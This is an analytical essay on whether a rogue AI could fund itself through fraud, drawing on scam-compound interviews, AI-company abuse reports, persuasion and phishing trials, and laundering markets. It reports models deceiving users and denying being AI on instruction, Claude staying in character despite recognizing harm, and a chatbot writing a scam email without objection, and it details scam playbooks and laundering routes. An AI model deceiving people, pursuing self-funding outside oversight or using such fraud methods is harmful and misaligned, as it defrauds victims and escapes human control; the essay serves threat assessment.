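The comparison doesn't measure how often a deepfake turns a refusal into a payment, because it includes only large, successful thefts. Estimating that would require knowing how many companies the thieves approached with and without deepfakes. The US indictment provides some limited evidence. The losses that Information Age lists range from $2.7 million to $11.6 million per victim, and at that rate between 11 and 48 victims would account for the whole $129 million. There were probably more victims, with smaller losses, but the men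 allegedly targeted thousands of companies, so most of their attempts seem to have failed even with cloned executives.

The older thefts suggest that an AI trying to fund itself wouldn't need fake video like that used against Arup. Emails and forged invoices were enough to steal over $100 million a decade ago, and current language models write both very well. But Rimasauskas also had a registered company with the right name and bank accounts that could take the payments.

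## Who does the work in romance and investment scams

The public record of the Arup theft hardly shows who did what. Romance-baiting scams are much better documented, because many of the workers were forced to take part and have described the work since getting out. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders and five victims between 2022 and 2025 for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025). Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of trafficking. The other 30 held more senior jobs, such as team leader, compound manager, money launderer or AI specialist.

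Almost all of the labour in romance and investment scams is writing messages, which language models do well. If any kind of fraud could already run without people, it would probably be this kind.

### Inside a scam compound

Gressel and colleagues divide the scam into three stages, which they call Hook, Line and Sinker: first contact, trust-building and extraction.

A worker starts by messaging large numbers of strangers, often pretending to have the wrong number, or by setting up dating profiles with bought identities. In the first few conversations, the worker has to find out the target's age, job, family background and investment experience, which the team uses to decide whether to continue. The team drops people who have little money, reply slowly or keep expressing doubts. The worker moves the rest to an encrypted messaging app, where the dating site can't monitor the conversation.

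Building trust takes weeks or months of daily chat. Workers follow playbooks and paste in scripted dialogue, so they don't need much charm of their own. One survivor played a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry. The gang chose that industry because most men wouldn't ask much about it and it made the persona look too well off to be after their money. Workers bring up investing gradually, as something the persona happens to be good at.

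Once the victim trusts the persona, the worker has to hand the case to a senior operator, who gets the victim onto a fake trading platform. The platform shows impressive gains and often lets the victim withdraw a small sum. (A survivor had heard that copies of such platforms, including source code, cost a little over $200 on the Chinese shopping site Taobao.) The victim then makes larger and more urgent investments. If the victim tries to withdraw the money, the scammers invent fees or freeze the account, and this continues until the victim gives up or has nothing left.

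A compound usually houses several "companies", each with its own divisions. The compound's managers provide offices, food and beds, and arrange protection from the local authorities. The companies have human resources departments and formal training. They also threaten violence against workers who miss quotas, and keep them in debt with inflated charges, including, in one case, a charge for breathing the sea air. Gressel and colleagues identified more than 500 suspected sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines.

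They mapped one division in Myanmar, with about 300 staff, using floor plans that survivors had sketched and staffing figures that its HR personnel confirmed. Roughly 260 of the staff (87 per cent) worked on first contact and trust-building. The other 40 or so (13 per cent) handled extraction, management, money laundering and the technical systems.

The 87 per cent figure comes from a single division and measures the share of people who do the chatting, not how much of the scam's difficulty lies in chatting. If a chatbot replaced all 260 chat workers, the gang would have far fewer people to feed and house, but it would still need the other 40 to get the money and keep it, and a rogue AI would have to do that work too.

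### ChatGPT as a writing aid

From late 2024 the researchers also asked insiders about AI. All 34 people they interviewed in that period said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Thirty mentioned reaching it through a VPN, which hides a user's location. Their bosses had told them to avoid Chinese models, for fear that the Chinese government was watching.

Workers routinely copied the victim's latest messages, or the whole chat, into ChatGPT and pasted the answer back. They used it to translate, to draft replies, and to make their own drafts sound like, say, an upper-class professional. At least three-quarters of the 34 described language tools of this kind, and at least three-quarters described short face-swapped video calls to "verify" the persona. Fewer than 35 per cent described anything more ambitious, such as having a model write many versions of the opening message, or having one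 worker use a model to answer several victims at once.

Gressel and colleagues had heard of models automating first contact, and over the previous year they had seen more automation early in trust-building. Nobody reported a model handling all of the trust-building or running a whole scam.

Interviews with scam workers are good evidence of how an ordinary compound worked in 2024 and 2025, but they are bound to miss an operation that has no workers. A worker in Myawaddy may also not know what the company's software team is testing in another building. So the interviews show that full automation wasn't normal, but they are much weaker evidence about whether anyone had managed it.

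More recent reporting shows how many people one scammer can reach with software. ABC News' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), an Associated Press investigation, describes Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man whom traffickers took to a scam centre in Myanmar. He posed as Ella, a 28-year-old Singaporean woman, and had four days to make each victim fall in love, while supervisors walked among the desks with electric batons. He chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift. Records he smuggled out indicate that he targeted some 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in a month.

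Those two numbers are hard to reconcile unless most of the 50,000 people got very little of Ella's attention. Over 30 days, that averages nearly 1,700 new people a day, so the great majority can hardly have got past the opening messages. The software seems to have helped most with reaching people and talking to them in their own languages.

The software ran chiefly on ChatGPT and Gemini, and the bosses also used it to monitor their workers. Scammers who bought such tools took in tens of millions of dollars in total, according to an analysis of cryptocurrency transactions by the tracing firm TRM Labs. It is unknown how much of that they would have earned without the tools, by using phrasebooks and more captive workers.

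### Why the gangs still use people

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that scam operations had not automated the chat because trafficked workers still cost less than paying for a model through its API, the interface other software uses to access it.

A gang running a compound in Myanmar has reason to use captive workers if they cost less than a chatbot. A rogue AI trying to fund itself has no captives, so it would only need its conversations to bring in more than they cost to run. A chatbot can easily make a profit and still be too expensive for the gang. The insiders' explanation is therefore weak evidence that models can't do the work. If anything, it suggests that the gangs thought a model could do at least some of it but objected to the price.

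Insiders consistently described extraction as too important to hand to software. This stage is short, and a mistake can waste weeks of work, so the syndicates give it to their most skilled people. Gressel and colleagues add that it requires improvisation, close attention to the victim's emotions, and control of the fake platform and the laundering.

Some of that is a judgement about what models can do, and it may already be out of date. In a seven-day trial by the same researchers, an AI agent persuaded more people to install a harmless app than trained humans did, though that is a much smaller request than asking people to hand over their savings. The rest is a judgement about risk. A gang with plenty of skilled closers has little to gain from trying a model on its most valuable victims, and would keep using its closers even if the model were nearly as good, whereas someone with no closers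 might well accept the model's lower success rate.

Gressel and colleagues write of the "inevitability" of full automation, because they expect model prices to fall and police raids to make buildings full of captives harder to run. But they also expect people to keep handling the final extraction of money from victims, which is hard to reconcile with full automation. The industry hasn't clearly started cutting its workforce either. ABC News reports satellite images of at least 25 new compounds deep inside Myanmar, all built since a crackdown along the Thai border in the autumn of 2025, which suggests that gangs still expect to need many workers.

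### What OpenAI found in its own accounts

When scammers use ChatGPT, OpenAI can read what they typed, so it can see the model's part in a scam in detail but has to guess at much of the rest. Its investigators divide scams into three stages, which they call the ping (cold contact), the zing (stirring up emotion) and the sting (taking the money).

OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) covers networks that probably came from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. Most of the scammers' requests to ChatGPT were for simple tasks like translation. A centre in Myanmar used it to draw up schedules and assign desks and dormitory places. One Cambodian operation texted Americans invitations to WhatsApp groups where half a dozen accounts were chatting about investment. One account posed as an expert and the rest as investors, some more confident than others. The scammers had written the whole conversation in Chinese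 and translated it in a single block.

Michael Flossman, who leads OpenAI's threat intelligence engineering, told reporters that the company saw "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities" in every case it had disrupted, according to WPTV's *‘Evolution, not revolution’*. OpenAI's full report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), rules out new capabilities only in the hacking cases. It describes the scam networks as building AI into workflows they already had.

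I think Flossman's remark is probably right about the gangs, though OpenAI has an interest in saying so and knows only about the cases it caught. The remark is less informative about AI acting alone. A gang that replaces its translators with ChatGPT gains only efficiency, because it could always have hired translators, but the model still does the translators' entire job. An AI with no staff would depend on replacing human workers in this way, and it wouldn't need to do anything that criminals couldn't already do.

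OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a scam network that the company calls "Date Bait". The scammers, very likely in Cambodia, bought social media ads for a dating and escort service called Klub Romantis and aimed them at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The ads led to a chatbot playing a flirtatious receptionist, which offered a menu of women and relationships, then sent the men to Telegram with a promo code.

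On Telegram, the network mixed automated replies with human operators who used ChatGPT. Once the man seemed to trust the receptionist, a "mentor" took over. The mentors were people who also used ChatGPT to write and translate their messages. They pushed the man through a series of increasingly expensive "missions", such as buying a VIP card or supporting a "chosen girl" in a competition. The scammers then made a final, larger demand, which they called the "kill". One victim received a letter demanding 20.5 million rupiah (about $1,200, although OpenAI's caption gives $12,000) to correct an invented data error. After the victim had paid as much as he could, the scammers blocked him.

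The chatbot worked alone only at the start, and people took over as targets came closer to paying, much as in the compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied. The staff were organised into lead generation, reception and supervisor teams. Judging by their own messages, they may have been dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify either figure. Even if the dollar figure is accurate, it is takings before wages, ads and any protection money the bosses paid, so it doesn't show what the chatbot earned.

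The same report covers "False Witness", in which scammers posed as lawyers who could recover money people had lost to earlier scams. They used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages to and from their targets. They also used it to make props, including a fake New York bar membership card, and to draft messages telling victims to pay in cryptocurrency and send screenshots as proof.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (late July 2026) describes a network that was no more automated. The network, probably in or around the Cambodian border city of Poipet, ran investment, romance and gambling scams and impersonated the police. It used ChatGPT for personas, translation and forged documents. It may have dealt with hundreds of targets. Some of the network's ChatGPT users mentioned individual victims losing thousands of dollars, but the total losses are unknown.

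Users in a Poipet scam gang asked ChatGPT to help keep records of workers' debts, fines and salary deductions, and some conversations referred to escape attempts and apparent detention. They also made advertisements for "chatter" jobs in Poipet, with flights, meals and visas included. The gang already had ChatGPT but was still offering to pay for flights to bring in people to chat, so it evidently didn't think the model could replace them, or didn't think replacing them was worth the trouble yet.

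### Getting in front of the victim

OpenAI doubts that these operations succeed because of the quality of their AI-written text. It thinks targeted advertising accounted for much of Date Bait's success. It saw a similar pattern in propaganda campaigns, where some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, apparently because some of the accounts posting them were much more popular. OpenAI admits that its evidence is too fragmentary to compare scams reliably, but the explanation is plausible because a message has to reach people before it can persuade them.

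The need to reach victims complicates the idea that an AI could support itself through its writing. It would need advertising accounts, phone numbers or established social media profiles, and would have to pay for them before the first victim paid anything. One survivor of a scam compound told Gressel and colleagues that the boss bought phone numbers and identities in bulk from data brokers, and that workers used them to register accounts. An AI could presumably buy the same things, but it would need starting money and would have to keep replacing accounts as platforms banned them. WhatsApp had already shut down the fake investment groups that OpenAI described in 2025.

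### Cases in which software did most of the talking

There appears to be no documented case from 2026 in which a chat or voice agent took someone from first contact to a fake investment or bank transfer without people doing part of the work. The Arizona Attorney General has repeated a warning from the credit-reporting company Experian that bots can now run romance scams around the clock without a human operator, but the warning doesn't include an example of such a scam.

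The absence of a known case is weak evidence that there are none. OpenAI and Anthropic both look for this kind of abuse and have every reason to publicise a striking example. But they can't see a criminal running a downloaded model on private hardware, and a victim who has been chatting to software for two months may never find out.

A year earlier, the AI was clearly assisting human scammers. Anthropic (2025) described a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that wrote romance-scam messages for people to send. The bot offered several models and advertised Claude as the one with high emotional intelligence.

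The closest thing to a scam that runs itself is a network of more than 20 dating apps that Anthropic described in September 2026. A Chinese app studio told users that everyone on the apps was human, but about three-quarters of the profiles were personas run by Claude. Over two weeks in April, more than 4,700 of these personas talked with at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages, or at most 94 per person on average. If each worker could handle 100 chats, as Koorimannil did, a compound would need 250 workers to chat with 25,000 people at once, almost as many chat workers as the Myanmar division had.

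The personas were instructed never to admit they were automated, and they took each user through a fixed sequence of conversational stages. Messages used up a quota, which users refilled by buying coins in the app. A user who matched only with personas could therefore have met, trusted and paid to message a machine with no person involved. Software also invented likes and profile visits, and tracked which users were becoming suspicious.

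The chat apps are a real example of software winning strangers' attention on a large scale to make money. But the personas never had to persuade anyone to transfer money, because the apps charged for the conversation automatically. Buying coins to keep chatting is also a much smaller step than moving one's savings to an unfamiliar platform. Anthropic does not say how much the apps earned.

People also did a good deal of the work. The studio hired gig workers for the live video calls and social media follows that Claude couldn't provide, and mixed their profiles with the fake ones. Even then, a smaller model suggested three replies at a time for the worker to tap. The studio built the apps with Claude's help, hid the payment system from app store reviewers, and got access to Claude through resellers because Anthropic doesn't serve China. Outside processors handled its payments, which a registered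 business can arrange fairly easily but a rogue AI perhaps can't.

Claude's instructions resembled those for an ordinary companion app, and neither the charges nor the deception was visible in any single chat. In a few of the chats Anthropic sampled, Claude recognized the harm in its written reasoning but stayed in character, including in some where the user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. The case shows that a model can do most of the talking in a deception without being told about it, but it is weak evidence of whether Claude would set up such a business for itself.

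Voice agents have also taken over much of the work in one kind of scam. Abnormal AI's *AI Meets Voice Phishing* (2026) describes ATHR, a platform that criminals can buy for $4,000 plus 10 per cent of their profits. It sends fake security alerts, supposedly from companies such as Google or the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, with a phone number to call. When the victim rings, either an AI voice agent or a human can take the call. The AI agent works through a ten-part script about suspicious activity on the account, which ends with the victim reading out a six-digit verification code. Meanwhile, a fake login page collects the password.

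Abnormal AI sells protection against attacks like these, and its evidence comes mostly from the ATHR platform's own screens. A dashboard listed 243 interactions and 12 active sessions but didn't show how many involved real victims or whether any lost money. ATHR delivers a password and a code that expires quickly, so someone still has to get into the account and move the money out before the owner notices.

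## Experiments on whether AI can win trust and compliance

Gangs have rarely left a romance scam entirely to software, so their scams provide little evidence of how well software would do alone. In an experiment, researchers can let software conduct the whole conversation and measure how people respond. Gressel and colleagues, who interviewed the scam-compound workers, also ran a trial in which an AI agent and a human each spent a week trying to win the same person's trust.

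### A week with two strangers

The volunteers came from one university's community and its wider networks. The researchers told them the study was about how people form relationships online, and that they would chat with two people on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes each per day for seven days. One of the two was an AI agent. The 22 volunteers who finished were from 12 countries, and most had a degree.

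The human partners worked at the university and had six hours of training. They and the agent followed similar seven-day plans based on scam playbooks. Each partner posed as someone of the opposite sex to the volunteer but kept the conversation platonic. On the last day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake trading platform a scammer would recommend.

Volunteers then rated both partners on standard questionnaires about trust. The AI's overall score was higher (p = 0.007, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about seven times in a thousand if there were no real difference). The gap was clearest for emotional trust and the feeling of connection. The AI also scored higher for reliability, but that gap could more easily have been due to chance (p = 0.076). The AI persuaded 46 per cent of volunteers to install its app, against 18 per cent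 for the human partners. Volunteers sent the AI 70 to 80 per cent of all their messages.

### How the agent passed as a person

Ordinary chatbots answer instantly, in long, tidy paragraphs, and never write first. To hide these traits, Gressel and colleagues built several programs around two language models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the messages, and GPT-4o mostly wrote summaries. Each day the software put together a new prompt with the persona's backstory, an agenda, a summary of each earlier day and the last 20 messages, which served as the agent's memory.

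Before sending a reply, the software split it into short messages, made the punctuation more casual, added small typos and waited, sometimes for minutes. If the chat went quiet, a model assessed whether the volunteer had signed off or might welcome a message, and the agent checked in if a message seemed welcome. The agent also went "offline" overnight.

The week's plan included some manipulation. On day four the persona had a fever and wrote no more than two sentences at a time, to attract sympathy. On day five it mentioned helping a friend improve a productivity app, and on day seven it asked the volunteer to download and review it.

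The agent made some glaring mistakes, such as forgetting a volunteer's name or introducing itself twice, but people accepted the excuse that it was forgetful that day. Some volunteers suspected an AI, but nearly all of them persuaded themselves otherwise. The agent needed only a single instruction not to reveal that it was an AI to deny being one. In a separate test, the researchers gave three models the same kind of prompt and asked each whether it was an AI, using five versions of the question 20 times each. The models did not admit to being an AI in any of the 300 answers.

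When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. The volunteers may also have noticed something odd during the week and ignored it, since they had nothing to lose by being wrong. Someone about to transfer their savings would have more reason to look into a doubt.

### Ten installs against four

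Of the 22 volunteers, about ten (46 per cent) installed the AI's app and four (18 per cent) installed the human's. Gressel and colleagues call this difference significant but don't report a test. Every volunteer received both requests, so the strength of the result depends on how many people installed both apps. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, a standard exact test gives p = 0.03. If nobody installed both, it gives p = 0.18, which would be weak evidence. The trust scores are therefore better evidence for the AI's advantage than the installs are.

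The two partners also recommended different apps. The AI suggested a productivity app it had mentioned two days earlier, and the human suggested a puzzle app under a different pretext. Some volunteers may have wanted one app more than the other. Swapping the apps for half the volunteers would have separated the app's appeal from the persuader's skill.

The human partners were staff doing the task as part of their normal work. They didn't have a scammer's months of practice, and no supervisor was threatening to beat them. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers would probably do better. Some of the AI's advantage may have come from its attentiveness, since volunteers described it as a very good listener. That advantage would carry over to a real scam, because software can give every target that much attention.

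Ten of the 32 people who enrolled withdrew, for lack of time or interest according to the researchers. A scammer fails when the target loses interest, so it might be fair to count the withdrawals as failures, which would make the AI's success rate 10 in 32, or 31 per cent. The withdrawals matter less for the comparison between the two partners, because anyone who left stopped talking to both.

Compliance was much easier to get in the trial than it would be in a scam. Volunteers had to chat every day to qualify for their fee, while most people who receive a scammer's first message never answer. Both partners also introduced themselves as part of the study team, so the volunteers had good reason to think that a university was behind the request to install an app. The 46 per cent compliance rate is probably far above what a stranger would get.

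The trial is still good evidence that software can keep someone's trust for a week without help, at least as well as briefly trained amateurs can. Its models were already dated by late 2026, and current ones would probably do better. The trial does not appear to have been repeated in 2026 with newer models or a larger group.

### Emails that people clicked

A phishing email needs much less trust than a week of conversation, because the recipient only has to click a link. Researchers can also test phishing emails on people going about their normal day. An early trial, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023), found that 30 to 44 per cent of recipients clicked the link in emails written by GPT-4, compared with 69 to 79 per cent for emails that people designed using expert rules.

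A year later, the gap seemed to have closed. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 trial with 101 people, recruited mainly through universities, who thought they had signed up for marketing emails. For half of them, software searched the web for information about each person and used it to write a tailored email. In some cases, two of the researchers could correct the email. The other half got either an email written by human experts or ordinary spam reworked to get past filters.

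| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Reworked spam | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| AI, with human corrections | 56% |

Running the models cost about four cents per email. The researchers took 34 minutes per person to do the same research and writing by hand.

With only about 25 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points between the AI and the experts. The experts also wrote one email for everyone, about a research project that could interest people in many fields, so the trial did not test how well they could tailor emails to individuals. A formatting accident also changed how the link appeared in 11 of their 24 emails. Of the people who received those 11, 72 per cent clicked, which leaves about 38 per cent for the other 13. Without the accident, the AI might have got more clicks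 than the experts. A much larger study, of 9,000 people at a university, found that AI-written emails that seemed to come from inside the organisation worked as well as those by communications staff, according to *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026).

The results for older people were less dramatic. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) worked with Reuters to send 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California. Twelve people (11 per cent) clicked. According to Reuters' account, republished by Carrier Management (2025), the test used nine different emails from five chatbots. Meta's chatbot wrote one of them, an offer of free coffee at a charity event, without objection, although the request stated that the goal was to scam people for money.

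The 12 people Heiding and Lermen describe as "compromised" only opened a link, which took them to a page explaining the study. The trial included no human-written emails for comparison, so it can't show whether AI made older people easier to fool. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails and received up to three within a few days, which may have made them more careful than usual. Still, 11 per cent is close to the click rate for the reworked spam in the university trial. The two groups were very different, but the similarity fits the idea that the high click rates in the university trial came more from researching each person than from fluent writing.

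Two surveys also suggest that personal detail makes AI-written messages more persuasive. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), people found the most personalised messages more convincing and were more likely to say they would click, though wrong or vague details made people suspicious. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), people rated AI-written emails as realistic and found the more personal ones less suspicious. Both surveys asked for opinions, so neither replicates the click trials.

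### Voice agents on the phone

In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024) connected GPT-4o's voice mode to a web browser and gave it instructions for five scams. In one, the agent posed as a bank employee, asked for the username, password and code, logged in to a real Bank of America account, and transferred money out of it. The phone platform ATHR leaves the last two steps to its users.

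The agents attempted each scam five times and succeeded in 36 per cent of attempts overall. The bank transfer took 26 browser actions and worked once in five tries. Many of the failures in other scams came from mishearing a password or username. Fang and colleagues put the average cost of a successful scam at under $0.75 and the cost of a successful bank transfer at $2.51, excluding failed calls. If a failed call cost as much as a successful one, each completed bank transfer would have cost about $12.50.

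The researchers played the victim themselves and acted as if they believed the caller, so the experiment tested only whether the software could do the clicking and typing. They also had a recipient ready for the money. The 20 per cent rate is out of date, since AI agents have become far better at using websites. But the need to persuade a real victim, which the experiment left out, would still limit what such a caller could steal.

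*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI could persuade people to give up sensitive information in vishing (voice phishing) calls. The researchers asked 240 people to play a secretary at an invented company and take three phone calls, without telling them that the callers were AI. One caller was malicious and tried to get the chief executive's direct number or the secretary's login or social security number.

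The malicious AI caller succeeded with 52 per cent of participants. It succeeded with 77 per cent of those who had only been asked to act professionally, and 33 per cent of those who had heard that thieves had already tricked the company by phone. Each success cost between $0.50 and $1.16. Many of those who resisted did so by offering to pass the request to a colleague or asking for an email, and the AI usually stopped trying after that.

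There was no human caller in this trial either, so nobody knows whether a person would have done better. The secrets were also invented, so participants lost nothing by giving away a password, and they may have thought the researchers wanted them to play a helpful secretary. The fall from 77 to 33 per cent is more informative than either figure alone, because it shows how strongly the result depended on what participants had heard beforehand.

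### When the request is for money

The closest thing to a measurement of AI getting money out of people is a charity fundraising experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The researchers gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus each and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a text chat. Some chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, some chatted with professional fundraisers from a firm that had previously raised over £800,000 for the charity, and a control group talked about something unrelated. Nobody was told whether their partner was human.

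On average, the AI raised donations by 21 pence above the control group, and the professionals raised them by 7 pence. With a sample this large, there is little doubt that the AI was better at this task. When the researchers gave the same people another £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what they donated. A scammer would not need the effect to last, because the victim would already have paid.

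The advantage may not carry over to a scam. In related experiments on political opinions, Hackenburg and colleagues attributed the AI's lead to the amount of information it supplied. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly. When they made it write about as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than elite debaters who had practised against it. An agent posing as a lonely woman in Singapore would also have to write briefly and slowly, as the one in the WhatsApp trial did. It would then lose much of that lead, but most scams take less skill than elite debaters have. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that people could hardly tell the AI's false claims from its true ones, which would help a scammer.

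Trust doesn't always affect what people do with money. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a real lottery for £97 and asked how much of it they would give to charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT and some with another person. The researchers truthfully told them which adviser they had, though only 64 per cent of those paired with a person believed it. Participants rated the AI much more trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser. Yet they pledged an average of £26 after talking to the AI, £28 after talking to a person and £30 with no advice, differences small enough to be due to chance. The AI was giving advice and had not been told to raise money, so the result doesn't contradict the fundraising trial. But it is a good reason not to use the WhatsApp trial's trust scores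 to predict payments.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) found a similar limit in a shopping experiment. An AI told to push sponsored books was very good at changing which book people picked. The researchers then offered each person a dollar in place of the book. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no reliable difference between those who had talked to the persuasive AI and the rest. In a pilot, nearly everyone took the cash when offered two dollars.

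### What it would take to measure stolen money

These trials measured clicks, stated trust, invented secrets and small favours. To get from a click to an income, Heiding and colleagues multiplied three numbers:

expected revenue per email = m × p × q

Here m is the money from one successful theft, p is the chance that the recipient clicks, and q is the chance that a click leads to a payment. They had measured p themselves and took $136 for m from an industry estimate. They found no credible figure for q, so they used the rates at which visitors to legitimate websites become customers, which range from 0.6 to 7.9 per cent. With the AI's click rate of 54 per cent, an email would bring in between $0.44 and $5.78. After including an estimated $16,120 to develop the system, they calculated that a phisher would need to email about 2,800 people to break even at the highest value of q and about 46,000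 at the lowest.

To measure q, researchers would have to approach people who didn't know they were in a study and ask them for amounts of their own money that would hurt to lose. They would need to assign people at random to an AI or to experienced human scammers, and count everyone approached, including those who never replied. They would then have to follow each payment until it was too late for a bank to reverse it. For a romance scam, this would take months. They would also need to log every time a person helped the software, or the results would be as hard to interpret as evidence from criminal cases.

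No ethics board could reasonably approve an experiment that takes people's savings. Boards do sometimes allow deception. The board that reviewed the WhatsApp trial accepted it because the risks were no greater than those of everyday online messaging, an honest design couldn't have answered the question, and the researchers would explain everything to participants straight afterwards. Taking someone's savings is riskier than everyday messaging. Asking volunteers to consent to a theft would also warn them to expect one, and a refund wouldn't undo the days they had spent believing the money was gone, or the loss of someone they thought they loved. Gressel and colleagues kept their trial to a week partly to limit emotional attachment. Figueiredo and colleagues thought that even extracting real personal data would be "ethically untenable".

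A permissible trial could get somewhat closer to a real scam by having an AI actively ask participants for money, with the same £97 at stake as in the lottery experiment. Participants would still be giving away money they had only just been promised, in a study they had agreed to join. Scam companies set quotas for their workers, so they presumably know how often a conversation ends in a payment, but they have no reason to publish the figure.

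## Receiving the money and turning it into computing power

The voice agent that Fang and colleagues tested could move money out of a bank account, but the researchers had already arranged a destination for the money. Thieves have to arrange their own, then keep the money away from the victim's bank and the police. A rogue AI would have to do the same and also find someone willing to sell it computing power.

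### After the victim pays

Fraudsters usually have bank transfers sent to an account belonging to a money mule or a shell company (a company that exists mainly on paper), because an account in their own name would make them easy to find. Some mules know they are handling stolen money, while others think they have a job processing payments or are doing a favour for someone they met online. Fraudsters abroad often rely on mules in the United States to get money through American banks, according to the US Treasury's *2026 National Money Laundering Risk Assessment*.

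Launderers then hurry to move the money before a bank freezes it. In a step called layering, they pass it through more accounts, splitting and recombining it, so that investigators have to follow a long trail of transfers. They often convert the money into a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency designed to hold a fixed value, usually one US dollar.

The US Treasury describes a man who pleaded guilty to laundering more than $73 million from fake cryptocurrency investments. He had accomplices open US bank accounts for shell companies, and he monitored the victims' incoming wire transfers. The group then converted the money into stablecoins and sent it to wallets its members controlled. Software could probably have done the monitoring and converting, but opening the accounts depended on people willing to deal with a bank.

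FinCEN (2026), the Treasury bureau that collects reports of suspicious transactions, analysed 33,904 reports about suspected scams of this kind, filed between September 2023 and the end of 2025. The reports covered about $12.7 billion in transactions. That total includes some transactions that financial institutions wrongly suspected and leaves out any scams they didn't notice or report.

### Markets that sell laundering

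Scam bosses can hire specialists to launder their money. Many of these specialists advertise on "guarantee" marketplaces, which operate mostly through channels on the messaging app Telegram. The marketplace holds the buyer's payment in escrow until the seller has done the work, and buyers leave reviews. Sellers also offer stolen data, deepfake tools and fake identity documents, according to TRM Labs' *The US Sanctions Xinbi, One of Southeast Asia's Largest Illicit Crypto Marketplaces* (2026).

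The largest of these marketplaces belonged to Huione Group, a Cambodian conglomerate that also ran a cryptocurrency exchange and a payment company with branches in several cities. *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy* (Reddick, 2026) reports that about $31 billion passed through the marketplace before it closed. The US Treasury accuses the group of laundering at least $4 billion of criminal proceeds between August 2021 and January 2025. The $31 billion covers all of the marketplace's business and the $4 billion only what officials attributed to crime, so neither is an exact measure of how much stolen money Huione handled.

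Blockchain analysts' estimates also vary a good deal. Elliptic puts the total for Xinbi Guarantee, the second-largest marketplace, at $24 billion or more, while TRM Labs puts it above $36 billion. The gap is wider for Chinese-language laundering networks as a whole. The Senate Banking Committee's *National Security Advisory* cites a Chainalysis estimate of just over $16 billion for 2025 and a TRM estimate of over $100 billion. Analysts have to decide which wallets belong to launderers, and they evidently use different criteria.

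Chainalysis described how these networks work in a January 2026 report. Some brokers recruit people to rent out their bank or exchange accounts. Teams of mules, known as "motorcades", move money between accounts or meet customers to exchange cash. Informal currency desks trade without identity checks. Other sellers offer rigged bets, or services that swap one cryptocurrency for another. Tom Keatinge of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, says much of the money that makes this possible comes from wealthy people in China who want to get around limits on taking money abroad.

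Published prices are scarce. "Black U" services sell cryptocurrency from hacks and scams, sometimes at 10 to 20 per cent below the normal rate, because the buyer takes on the risk of seizure or prosecution. This discount applies to money already in cryptocurrency, so it doesn't include the cost of getting a victim's transfer out of a bank. One motorcade added 30,000 yuan (about $4,220) for long-distance trips.

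### Seizures, sanctions and new names

Governments have put pressure on these businesses, which have mostly responded by changing their names. FinCEN's *Definition of Huione Group* (2026) traces Huione's changes. Huione Guarantee became Haowang Guarantee in October 2024, after bad publicity, and in December it announced that it was buying a stake in another marketplace, Tudou Guarantee. In May 2025 FinCEN proposed cutting the group off from American banks. Telegram banned Haowang soon afterwards, and Haowang directed its customers to Tudou.

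The payment company did much the same. Cambodia's central bank withdrew Huione Pay's licence in early 2025, and by November signs for a company called H-Pay had replaced Huione Pay's at its headquarters and several branches. A journalist who called the old hotline was advised to use H-Pay's app. One scam compound required H-Pay for all payments on site.

In October 2025 FinCEN issued its final rule cutting the group off from American banks. Cambodia revoked H-Pay's licence too in April 2026, and in June FinCEN proposed extending the ban to H-Pay and to any "successor entity". To estimate the paperwork this would cause, FinCEN assumed a 50 per cent chance of having to name another successor in a given year, because it had no data on the likelihood.

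Xinbi took over much of Huione's trade. By early September 2026 it had more than 4,600 vendors, according to figures Reddick reports. Britain had sanctioned it in March, and the United States followed on 9 September, seizing $52.8 million from 52 wallets linked to the platform. That is about 0.2 per cent of the $24 billion Xinbi had processed, but money passes through a marketplace quickly, so its wallets may never hold very much at once. Elliptic's co-founder, Tom Robinson, expected Xinbi to try to relaunch but thought the sanctions would make that very hard.

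The authorities made a far larger seizure in a case against Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate. In October 2025 US prosecutors charged its chairman with running scam compounds that used forced labour. They also moved to confiscate about 127,271 bitcoin, worth around $15 billion when the government seized it. The United States and Britain sanctioned 146 people and organisations connected with the group. Orrick's *Federal agencies take coordinated action to disrupt alleged scam network* (2026) reports that the US Treasury sanctioned nine more people and 26 more entities in June 2026, in a follow-up action against a scam network it had first sanctioned in October 2025.

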